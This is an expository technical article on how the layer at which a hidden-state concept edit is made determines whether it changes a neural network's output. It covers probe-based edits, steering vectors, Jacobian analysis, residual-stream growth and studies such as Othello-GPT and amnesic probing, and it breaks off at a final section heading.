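# How the choice of layer determines whether a hidden-state concept edit changes a model's output

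## Concept edits and the layers where they can be made

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. A concept edit is a change to a hidden state meant to give a new value to a property of the input that people can name, such as fluid in the lungs on an X-ray or the grammatical structure of a sentence. The hope is that the remaining layers will then produce the output that matches the new value. Researchers use concept edits to correct a classifier's mistakes and to test whether a network relies on a concept.

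The choice of layer for an edit matters a good deal because later layers can undo an early change, while a change made just before the output has little computation left to act through.

### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a running sum. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. First, an attention block assigns weights to the streams at the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture to the current one. Then a feedforward block, usually called an MLP, processes the current position alone and adds its output. The hidden state at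 a layer is the sum so far.

Blocks only add to the stream, so a later block can remove something only by adding its negative. Modern models also rescale the stream to a standard size before each block reads it (layer normalisation), so a block's response to an edit depends on the edit's size relative to the rest of the stream. An edit to one token's hidden state can affect other positions only through attention blocks in later layers.

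After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Image classifiers also have hidden states, and for a concept edit the details of the architecture matter less than having a layer where the network can be split. Splitting the network f at a layer gives two parts. The first, h, maps the input x to the hidden state z = h(x), and the second, g, maps z to the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The edit replaces z with another vector z′, so the output becomes g(z′).

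### Editing through a probe

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a recipe that works on any pretrained network. One of their illustrations is a classifier that takes a grizzly bear for an otter. A user corrects concepts such as "timid" and "fierce", and the predicted class flips. The recipe has three steps:

1. Train a *probe* q, a small model that predicts the concept values c from the hidden state z. This takes a modest set of examples with concept labels; the network itself needs none.
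2. For the input at hand, find a hidden state z′ that lies close to z and from which the probe reads the desired values c′.
3. Run g on z′ and take the new output.

The second step is an optimisation problem. Laguna and colleagues look for the z′ that minimises

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where L is the probe's prediction loss, d is a distance (Euclidean in their main experiments), and λ sets how much agreement with the probe is worth relative to staying close to z. They solve it by gradient descent, starting from z. Larger values of λ gave more effective edits. They also pushed hidden states into unfamiliar territory: on synthetic data, at λ = 0.4, many edited states already lay outside the region that ordinary ones occupy. The default in their experiments was 0.8, so g was probably often working on vectors unlike anything it met in training.

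With a linear probe and a single concept, no search is necessary. Let the probe's score be s = w·z + b, and let t be the target score. Moving z along w changes the score, while moving it at right angles to w adds distance and leaves the score alone, so the shortest edit runs purely along w. A step of k times w raises the score by k‖w‖². Setting that equal to t − s gives

z′ = z + ((t − s) / ‖w‖²) w

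This formula reaches the target exactly, which corresponds to a very large λ. With a finite λ, the edit falls somewhat short of the target. For a yes-or-no concept, the score usually passes through a logistic function. Full certainty would require an infinite score, so the editor chooses a finite t.

For example, in two dimensions, let w = (2, 1), b = −1 and z = (1, −2). The probe's score is s = 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability that the concept is present. Suppose the target score is t = 4, or 98%. Then t − s = 5 and ‖w‖² = 5, so the edit adds w once, giving z′ = (3, −1). The new score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which matches the target.

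### Target-value edits and additive edits

The edit above is a *target-value edit*, whose size depends on how far the current score is from the target. An *additive edit*, z′ = z + αv, adds the same vector whatever the current score, with α setting the strength. The vector v is called a steering vector and is often the mean difference between hidden states with the concept and those without it.

The additive and target-value edits can give the same result. For the hidden state (1, −2), with v = w and α = 1, both produce (3, −1). A second input has hidden state (2, 1) and already scores 4, so the target-value edit leaves it unchanged, while the additive edit moves it to (4, 2) and raises its score to 9. An additive edit therefore controls how much the score changes, whereas a target-value edit controls its final value. This difference matters when comparing layers, because the same α can be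 a large edit at one layer and a negligible one at another.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both kinds of edit on a classifier whose internal coordinates each stand for a concept. The main experiment adds a positive offset to the coordinate of every concept labeled as present in an image, regardless of the coordinate's original value. A separate example corrects a wrong prediction by setting one concept response to zero.

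Classifiers of this type are called concept bottleneck models. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, study a design in which the network first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. When a concept value is replaced, the second part therefore has no other information to use. Even in this design, the choice of which concepts to correct matters a lot. On a dataset of bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. In an ordinary network, by contrast, g receives the whole of z and the probe played no part in training, so g need not use the direction w.

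### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues measure whether such edits help with a quantity they call *intervenability*. It is the average, over inputs and over the concept values supplied, of

loss of f(x) − loss of g(z′)

where both losses compare the prediction with the true answer y. If an edit raises the probability of the right class from 0.5 to 0.7, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36, and that input contributes about 0.33. Usually the supplied values are the correct ones for a random subset of the concepts.

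Intervenability measures how much an edit improves the output rather than how much it changes it, so an edit that moves the output in the wrong direction scores below zero. Laguna and colleagues point out that a network whose hidden states already track the concepts almost perfectly has little room to improve when given the correct values.

Before fine-tuning, ordinary networks responded to edits on synthetic data, two sets of animal photographs, and the general image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but classifiers trained on the chest X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert did not. The X-ray classifiers predicted whether a radiograph showed any finding, and the concepts were the other labels from the radiologist's report, such as edema or fracture. The classifiers' lack of response seems odd, because correct values for these labels should nearly determine the answer.

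Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray classifiers may not rely strongly on these attributes. The obvious alternative explanation is a weak probe, but the evidence for that is mixed. The MIMIC-CXR probe had a 0.74 chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one, slightly better than the probes on synthetic data (0.72) and CIFAR-10 (0.71), where edits did work. On a measure more sensitive to false alarms, it scored only 0.17, compared with 0.71 on synthetic data and 0.80 on CIFAR-10, although that measure also tends to be low when positives are rare.

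Their fine-tuning experiment is more telling, I think one can fairly say, than the raw comparison.

 They trained only g to respond to edits and left h and the probe as they were. For any given X-ray and any given correction, the edited state z′ was therefore identical before and after. Yet after tuning, the edits improved predictions on both X-ray collections. Whatever blocked them before lay in the later layers. (The tuning taught g to respond to edited states, so it does not reveal what the original g was doing with them.)

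In their appendices, Laguna and colleagues vary λ, the order in which concepts are corrected, the type of probe, the distance measure and the underlying vision network, but not the layer they edit. In the fully connected network for the synthetic data, they edited the third layer, which is followed only by one linear layer and a logistic function. In the image classifiers built on ResNet-18, a standard vision network, they edited the second of the four fully connected layers that follow it. Whether the X-ray classifiers would have responded to an edit at a different layer is an open question.

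### A new reading and an unchanged output

An edit can change a probe's reading at the edited layer to the new value without changing the model's output. This can happen even in the two-dimensional case. Suppose g computes its output as the first coordinate minus twice the second. Editing z = (1, −2) to z′ = (3, −1) raises the probe's reading from 27% to 98%, but g outputs 5 for both because it depends only on a direction at right angles to w.

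In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited hidden states in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where "was" fits one grammatical structure and "were" fits the other. They changed the hidden state until a probe detected the structure they wanted. The edits changed the word-filling model's predictions, but not those of a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions.

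The second model may still use syntax, for a reason Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) gave in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*. Suppose z holds two identical copies of the concept, and the probe learns from one while g uses the other. An edit made through the probe then changes only the first copy, which g does not use. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) makes the same argument about redundant neurons. To check for redundancy, Tucker and colleagues split BERT's hidden states into halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. In the word-filling model, the halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information) and the whole carried only 2.7, so most of the information was present in both halves.

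To fix this, they hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, which forced it to learn from every copy of the information. Edits through these "dropout probes" had effects in fine-tuned models where edits through the older probes had none. They also typically worked better at earlier layers. Layer sweeps, which repeat the same edit at each layer in turn, can test this pattern directly.

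Incomplete edits are a general problem. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits on completeness (how fully the concept changes) and selectivity (how little everything else changes), and every method tested showed a tradeoff between the two. Edits that gave the concept a different value were more complete than edits that removed it, and the most reliable methods had the most consistent effect on the model's behaviour.

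Redundancy is only part of the explanation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, even though it changed the probe's output far more. The gap was smaller on statements not used for the ranking (12% against 8.5%), and all of these results come from one layer.

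Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, varied the layer in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count shapes. They copied whole hidden states from one image's run into another's, rather than editing through a probe, and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those hidden states left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but the swaps flipped the prediction. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have led them to edit the object patches where edits had no effect. At the position from which the network takes its final answer, the count was readable from the middle layers onward, but swapping the hidden state affected the prediction only in the last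 layers.

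## Calculating how an edit travels to the output

Every concept edit adds a vector d to a hidden state. In an additive edit, d is αv, and in a target-value edit, it is z′ − z. When d is small, we can use calculus to estimate how the later layers change it.

### The first-order estimate

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which record how fast each output coordinate changes as each input coordinate changes. Multiplying a small change in the layer's input by this matrix gives, approximately, the change in its output. The next layer's Jacobian converts that into a further change, and so on through the network. If the edit comes after layer 21 of a 24-layer model, the final hidden state moves by about J·d, where

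J = J₂₄ · J₂₃ · J₂₂

For an edit after layer 2, the product contains 22 matrices. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix U then gives

change in logits ≈ U · J · d

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses the same estimate across token positions. A small change at one position shifts the final hidden state there and at every later position, so an edit has a separate J for each position it can affect.

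Most models also normalise the final hidden state before the unembedding, and this alters the estimate. The common version, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out, divides the state by its root-mean-square size r and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive the Jacobian of the division step. It deletes the part of a change that points along the state itself and divides the rest by r. With Γ for the gains and P for the deletion,

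change in logits ≈ (1/r) · U · Γ · P · J · d

An edit that only lengthens the final state doesn't change the logits, and any other edit has half as much effect on them when the final state is twice as long.

The estimate is good only for small edits, because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the edit's size (*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, 2026). Jaca and colleagues tested small edits by nudging a token's starting vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance scaled as the size of the nudge to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, close to the power of 1 that a linear response predicts. Their nudges were tiny, though, and Laguna and colleagues found that concept edits are often large enough to push hidden states outside their usual range. The estimate is better for tracing where an edit goes than for predicting the new logits.

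J also depends on the input. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that an average of Jacobians over many prompts can look unlike any of the individual Jacobians. In their analysis, the average effect of a fixed vector is the product of three quantities: the size of the responses, their agreement across later token positions, and their agreement across prompts. For example, if a steering vector raises a logit by 2 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the logit substantially on every prompt.

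### Direct and indirect paths

Since a transformer block only adds to the residual stream, its Jacobian is I + F, where I is the identity matrix (the stream passing through unchanged) and F is the block's own response to the change. For an edit with two blocks still to come,

(I + F₂₄)(I + F₂₃) = I + F₂₃ + F₂₄ + F₂₄F₂₃

The I term is the *direct path*, along which the residual stream carries the edit unchanged to the unembedding. The other terms are *indirect paths*, which pass through layer 23, layer 24, or both. Each additional layer between the edit and the output doubles the number of paths, so an edit after layer 2 of a 24-layer model has about four million.

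An indirect path can carry several effects at once, because an edit to the residual stream changes a later layer's queries and keys (which set how much each token attends to the others), its values (the content that attention moves) and its MLP output (*Don't Lose Focus*, 2026).

This expansion also shows how later layers undo an edit. The direct path always delivers d in full, so any cancelling must come from the indirect paths. If each block responds to a change in the concept by writing −0.2 times that change, the sum over paths after two blocks is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.64. After 22 blocks it is 0.007, because the indirect paths together contribute −0.993. Ablation experiments can identify components that oppose a signal in this way.

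The balance between the two kinds of path changes with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model. The ratio of the overall size of F to that of I + F fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. Late blocks therefore leave much more of their input unchanged than early blocks, which change most of it.

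Very large edits behave differently, and here there is an exact result. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the logits after an additive edit as

unembedding of norm(h + αv + R(α))

where h is the original state at the edit layer, αv is the direct path and R(α) collects everything else. Each block reads a normalised stream, so its output has a ceiling, and R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually αv swamps the rest and the logits depend on v alone, whatever the prompt. At α = 200, the likeliest next tokens under an edit toward "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter". Later blocks can therefore cancel a modest edit but not an arbitrarily strong one. Raising α until the edit gets through is a poor remedy, however, since the model gradually stops responding to its prompt.

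### What changes with the edit layer

An early edit passes through more blocks, and each can shrink or redirect it. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the blocks' Jacobians together and calculated the product's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer but about 7 for the whole stack, out of 4,096 directions. A change at the bottom of the network reaches the top mainly through those few directions, and there is no particular reason to expect a concept edit to lie along them. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and 42 after. These calculations ran each block on a single token in isolation, so they leave out what attention brings in from other positions.

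Redirection is also strongest in the early layers. On a scale where 1 means that a block's main output directions match its main input directions, Llama's layer 2 scored about 0.04 and layer 29 about 0.70. Redirection doesn't necessarily erase an edit, because the model may represent the concept along a different direction by then. The edit's effect depends on whether it arrives along the direction that later blocks use.

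At the other extreme, an edit after the last block has only the direct path. With the normalisation described above, its effect has an exact form:

new logits = (r / r′) · old logits + (1 / r′) · U · Γ · d

where r′ is the size of the state after the edit. The old logits all shrink or grow by a common factor, and the edit adds a multiple of one fixed list of scores, UΓd. Suppose the aim is to make the model treat a subject as plural. That might call for "were" in one sentence and "run" in another, but an additive edit at this point raises the same tokens in both. No attention block remains to carry it to other positions, either.

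Attention can also bring back the old concept value after an edit at a single token. Suppose an attention head copies a concept's value and divides its attention equally between the edited token and three earlier ones. If the edit changes the value from 0 to 1 at its token and the others still hold 0, the head writes 0.25. In a language model that attends only backward, an edit at a later token cannot change the earlier ones, so their copies of the old value remain available to every layer above. Jaca and colleagues saw something related when they limited how far back each token could attend. With windows of intermediate size, the unchanged text around a disturbance suppressed its effect on the first generated tokens, and by the time enough new text had accumulated, the disturbed prompt was outside the window.

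Editing every relevant position closes off this route and also lets attention carry the edit's effect to later tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes edits made only at image positions, while the model processes the prompt. These edits still influence the answer because later tokens attend to the stored keys and values.

A plain feed-forward network has no other positions. In the split f(x) = g(h(x)), the edited state z′ is all that g receives, so the old value can return only if z′ itself still contains it, as in the redundant copies that Tucker and colleagues studied. (A skip connection that bypasses the edited layer would give it another way back.)

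### A toy model with a middle peak

A small calculation shows how these effects can combine to favour the middle of a network. Take a 24-layer model and follow a single number, the deviation, which is how far the concept's value sits from where it would have been without the edit. The rules are:

- An edit sets the deviation to 1.
- Each later block removes a fifth of the deviation it receives.
- Only layers 12 to 18 read the concept, and each moves the output by the deviation at its input.

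This is a toy. It reduces the hidden state to one number, and the rates and layer numbers are made up.

After an edit after layer 11, layer 12 reads a deviation of 1, layer 13 reads 0.8, layer 14 reads 0.64, and so on down to 0.26 at layer 18, for a total of 3.95. An edit after layer 2 passes through nine blocks before layer 12 reads it, which leaves 0.8⁹ = 0.134 of the deviation and a total of 0.134 × 3.95 = 0.53. Only layers 17 and 18 read an edit made after layer 16, so its total is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. No layer reads an edit made after layer 18, so its total is 0.

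Changing the rules one at a time shows where the peak comes from:

| Rules | Edit after layer 2 | After layer 11 | After layer 16 | After layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.53 | 3.95 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Blocks leave the deviation alone | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Blocks enlarge it by a tenth | 22.4 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Blocks remove a fifth, but every layer reads | 4.96 | 4.73 | 4.16 | 3.69 |

Early edits are weak in the toy model only if the deviation shrinks (*attenuation*) and the model does not read the concept until later layers. If every layer reads the concept, an early edit does best despite attenuation, because the most layers read it. The drop after layer 11 requires only that fewer reading layers remain. The toy model therefore shows that middle-layer edits would work given attenuation and a band of reading layers in the middle, but it does not explain why they do work.

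An edit after layer 18 scores 0 because the calculation omits the direct path from the edit to the logits. If the unembedding also reads the deviation, with the same weight as a layer, an edit after layer 18 scores 0.26 and an edit after layer 24 scores 1. With this path included, the effect rises again for edits near the end of the model, but this late rise comes entirely from the edit's direct effect on the logits.

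Some evidence suggests that real models also have a middle band. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Anthropic work found that edits along directions taken from the averaged Jacobian had strong effects in one continuous range of middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the layers where such directions are most informative in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth. That range is much wider than the toy model's band, and it concerns reading concepts out of the model rather than editing them.

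### The same vector at different depths

The toy example gives every edit a size of 1, but a transformer block responds to an edit's size relative to the hidden state, so an edit of size 1 has different effects at different depths. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the direction of the hidden state is mostly what matters. Adding a vector of length 5 can change the direction of a state of length 20 substantially, but it barely changes the direction of one of length 500.

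The stream usually gets longer from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L. To overwrite this sum, a later layer must write a vector of similar length, which makes the stream longer still. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, an older language model. Over that span the stream becomes 4.9 times as long, so a vector 10% as long as the stream at layer 5 would be about 2% as long as the stream at layer 41. But in some of the models they examined, the length fell over part of the depth.

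Heimersheim and Turner suspect that the residual stream grows from layer to layer because normalisation makes old content hard to delete but easy to outweigh with larger new content. If so, an edit can fade without any block opposing it, because later blocks write larger updates. At 4.5% growth per layer, an edit keeps 67% of its relative size after nine layers, compared with 13% in the toy model.

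Hidden states can grow much more steeply in more recent models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes hidden states that lengthen by orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. It also reports that, across 16 language models, the learned gains in the normalisation steps tend to increase with depth, most clearly before the MLP blocks. These larger gains amplify the normalised input to later blocks, which should offset some of the dilution.

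The growth of the residual stream complicates comparisons between layers. Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector after layer 2 in one run and after layer 11 in another, and no block in between reacts to it. By layer 12 the two edits are identical and equally small relative to the stream. The early edit is larger relative to the stream when it is added, but this matters only to layers 3 to 11, which may respond strongly to it or stop working properly.

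The alternative is to match relative size, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* does by scaling each edit to the average length of the hidden states at the edited positions. The early vector is then shorter, and at GPT2-XL's growth rate it would be two-thirds the size of the later one at layer 12. Both conventions affect the comparison between layers, because equal vectors risk overwhelming the early layers and equal relative sizes make the early edits smaller.

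### Measured growth of perturbations

Two studies from 2026 measured how large a disturbance becomes as it passes through a real model. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved hidden states in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model, by 5 units, when typical states were 15 to 25 units long. They moved each state either by rotating it in a random direction at constant length or by changing only its length. By the final layer, the displacement had grown 24.8-fold, to 123.8 units, after a rotation and 7.8-fold, to 38.9 units, after a change in length.

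The Jacobian account fits the gap between them. Normalisation removes any change along the state's own direction, so changing only the state's length does not affect the next block's output, and only the direct path carries the change forward. The block then adds its usual output to a state of a different length, so the sum points in a slightly different direction than it would without the edit. That change in direction does affect the output of later blocks.

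The growth figures are larger than a single edit would produce, because Vardhan and Teja disturbed the model again at every layer from 8 to 15, at all token positions. Between layer 15 and the final layer, with no new disturbances, direction changes grew about 3.4-fold and magnitude changes about 3.1-fold. Most of the gap between direction and magnitude therefore opened while they were still adding disturbances.

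They also estimated how much of the damage passed through attention, by restoring the attention outputs from an undisturbed run. This undid 28.4% of the damage to next-word prediction from changes of direction and 15.2% of the damage from changes of magnitude. The pattern may not hold in all models. In TinyLlama, which uses a different type of normalisation, small changes of magnitude did about five times as much damage as changes of direction. The algebra above does not explain this, since TinyLlama's normalisation also discards length.

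Jaca and colleagues found a different pattern when they made tiny disturbances at a single token before the first layer. The disturbances grew rapidly over the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The same pattern appeared in a second model, Phi-4-mini. The researchers attribute the early growth to attention and MLP blocks, both of which can amplify a disturbance, and interpret the late shrinkage as the model settling on its next token.

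The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vardhan and Teja report the disturbance's size at only three depths, so their data would not show a peak shortly before the end of the network. Their disturbances were also much larger and started mid-network. Neither study edited a concept. Both measured the total length of the disturbance, which can grow while the part that represents the concept disappears.

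A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can grow while its effect on the concept shrinks. Let the first coordinate of the disturbance be the concept and the second be everything else. Suppose each block keeps 0.8 of the concept coordinate, multiplies the other coordinate by 1.2 and adds half of the incoming concept coordinate to it. An edit of (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.5) after one block, (0.64, 1.0) after two and (0.33, 2.70) after five. By then the disturbance is 2.7 times its original length, but the change to the concept has shrunk by two-thirds. Distinguishing this from an edit that survived intact requires measuring the concept again at a later layer.

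## Experiments that read the concept again after the edit

Researchers can track an edit by changing a concept at one layer, letting the forward pass continue, and reading the concept again at every later layer. Each layer needs its own probe, because the network may represent the concept along a different direction there. Researchers also need readings from a run without the edit for comparison, because the readings may change from layer to layer even when nothing is edited.

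Let q_ℓ be the probe's reading at the edit layer and q_m the reading at a later layer m. The share of the edit that survives to layer m is then

survival = (q_m with the edit − q_m without it) / (q_ℓ with the edit − q_ℓ without it)

A survival ratio of 1 means the whole change remains, and 0 means the probe's reading is the same as it would have been without the edit. In the toy model above, survival falls by a fifth per block. Few experiments report this ratio, and some report only whether the probe has returned to its old answer, which can happen even when survival is 1.

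### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) edited the board state that a small transformer appears to track while predicting Othello moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a single disc can therefore affect which moves are legal.

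Othello-GPT has 8 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without being given the board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. At each layer, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe's error fell from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7, then rose to 4.6% after layer 8. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer.

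Since the probe is nonlinear, the one-step formula for a target-value edit does not apply. Li and colleagues used gradient descent instead, repeating the step

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where x is the hidden state, α is the step size and L is the probe's loss measured against a board with one disc changed. They edited only the hidden state at the most recent move.

In one case the paper illustrates, the disc on square C4 was flipped to black after layer 5, but one layer later the probe again read the original colour. Repeating the edit at later layers kept the disc black. The paper provides 100 cases of this kind but doesn't report how often the disc flipped back.

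Their full procedure therefore edits the state after a starting layer L_s, runs one more layer, edits again, and continues through layer 8. They tested it on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. For an altered board with N legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the model's N highest-scoring moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Starting at L_s = 4, which edits five layers, worked best. The mean error was then 0.12 on the reachable positions and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 on the same altered boards without an edit. Each wrong move counts twice, once for itself and once for the legal move it displaced, so an error of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 positions.

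Li and colleagues had expected an edit at one layer to fail. Attention in later layers can restore the old board from the hidden states of earlier moves, even if no layer responds to the edit. Suppose a probe's score for a disc is +2 after layer 5, where positive means white and negative means black, and the edit changes it to −1. If layer 6 adds 3 points toward white, as it would have without the edit, the score returns to +2 and the disc reads as white again. The unedited run would have reached +5, so the gap between the two runs is still 3 and survival is 1. The probes become more accurate up to layer 7, which suggests that the layers do keep adding evidence about the board. To show that layer 6 counteracts the edit, an experiment would have to show that the gap shrinks.

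Another possibility is that the edit changed the probe's output at the edited layer but not the information the model uses. The probe at layer 6 would then read the old colour because the edit left the model's own representation of it unchanged. This cannot be true of all the edits, since the repeated ones changed the model's moves almost perfectly.

There is little evidence on single-layer edits in Othello-GPT. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing only one layer had a positive effect in Li and colleagues' results. But their edits always ran from the starting layer through the last, so the one-layer case must be an edit after layer 8 alone, where no later layer can undo it. It therefore provides no evidence about a single edit after layer 4. Li and colleagues also found that editing only the deepest layers worked less well, which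 they attributed to the model having too little computation left to work out the new legal moves. Starting too early was a problem because the first layers do not yet represent the board reliably.

Two follow-up studies edited the board with linear directions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the predictions changed only when the edits covered enough layers. It suggests that either the model still uses older board information elsewhere in the residual stream or later components undo the edit. Ablation experiments can test the second explanation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited the state after one move to resemble the state after another and checked whether the scores for the next move changed to match. This mostly worked in the middle layers and early in games. In the last few layers, edits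 had little effect on the predicted move, although the probe was near its most accurate there.

### Removing a concept instead of changing it

An edit can also delete a concept's value without replacing it. If the concept becomes readable again at a later layer, the network has rebuilt it without having to override a false value.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's hidden states to remove part-of-speech information. They trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state, then removed the directions it used. They repeated this with new classifiers until one could do hardly better than always guessing the most common tag. Then they ran the remaining layers and trained a new probe at each one to predict part of speech again.

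When BERT's input included the word, removing the concept in the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points. Removing it in the later part of the network lowered accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

The pattern reversed when a mask token hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context. Part of speech was then harder to recover after removal at an early layer than at a late one. Removal at layer 2 had the largest effect, with probes on later layers scoring between 32.7% and 42.1%. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 31.76%.

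The difference is probably because a visible word usually indicates its own part of speech. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, so the hidden state can still encode the word's identity nonlinearly, and later layers can use it to recover the part of speech. At a masked position, they have no visible word to use. This doesn't explain why the later layers failed to gather the missing information from context again, and Elazar and colleagues don't answer that question.

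Elazar and colleagues applied the removal to every token except special ones, such as the markers at the start and end of the text, so unedited neighbours are probably not the main source of the recovery. The result in the visible-word setting looks more like recomputation from what the removal left behind than copying from other tokens.

The effect on BERT's word predictions roughly follows the same pattern. When the word was visible, removing part of speech reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points, and slightly improved predictions at some layers. When the word was masked, removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12. Early removal therefore affected predictions less when the word was visible, which is also when the concept was easier to rebuild afterward. The comparison between layers is rough because Elazar and colleagues did not delete the same number of directions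 at each layer.

Whether a concept counts as recovered depends on whether the probe was trained before or after the edit. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary runs, so those probes test whether the concept has returned in its usual form. A probe trained after the edit can also detect the concept in a new form, including one that the rest of the network may not use.

### Editing every token

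If attention restores an old value by copying it from unedited tokens, editing all the tokens should prevent the recovery. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Subliminal Clocks* on diffusion language models, which start from a row of mask tokens and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. These models receive no explicit signal of how far along they are, but the researchers found that probes could read the fraction of tokens already filled in, called τ, from a single hidden state at any layer.

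The edit to τ uses the average hidden state at each layer for each of 100 stages of the process. It subtracts the current stage's average from every token's hidden state and adds the target stage's average. As in a target-value edit, the size of the change depends on how far the current value is from the target.

Researchers edited the hidden state at layer 6 of LLaDA, a 32-layer model, to shift it toward a different stage of generation, then compared the probes' readings with those from an unedited run. The gap between the readings shrank through the later layers and had nearly disappeared by the final blocks. Only an edit toward stage 100, where all the tokens are filled in, left a gap even in deep layers.

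The edit changed every token's state at layer 6, so the old value did not come from an unedited token. But the hidden states could still show which tokens were masks, and later layers could count them again. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes τ several times. They also found that attention and MLP outputs represent τ with opposite signs, and they suspect that this helps with the correction.

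Growth of the residual stream may account for part of the fading, because the probes rescale their input and so respond to an edit's relative size. The probes are also less accurate in the last layers, where they explain only a little over half of the variation in τ. At that accuracy, a probe would show roughly half of a true difference on average, so the inaccuracy could halve the measured gap but not eliminate it.

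The exception for stage 100 is harder to interpret because Rulli and colleagues report the size of the remaining gap, not the share of the initial gap that survived. If later layers removed 90% of every edit, an initial gap of 0.2 would shrink to 0.02 and one of 0.8 to 0.08, so the larger edit would seem to resist correction even though both had faded at the same rate. The same problem affects their finding that edits toward stage 100 reach deeper layers when generation has just begun, since those are the largest edits. Size is probably not the full explanation, because edits toward a low target late in generation are also large, yet they saw only edits toward 100 reach the last layers.

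The output results agree with the probes. Edits in LLaDA's early layers affected its predictions about as much as random edits of the same length. At layer 29, edits changed the predicted probabilities about twice as much as random ones did. Editing toward a later stage made the model more confident, and editing toward an earlier stage made it less confident. The best layers for editing τ were near the end of the network, not in the middle.

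### When an edit fades along its original direction

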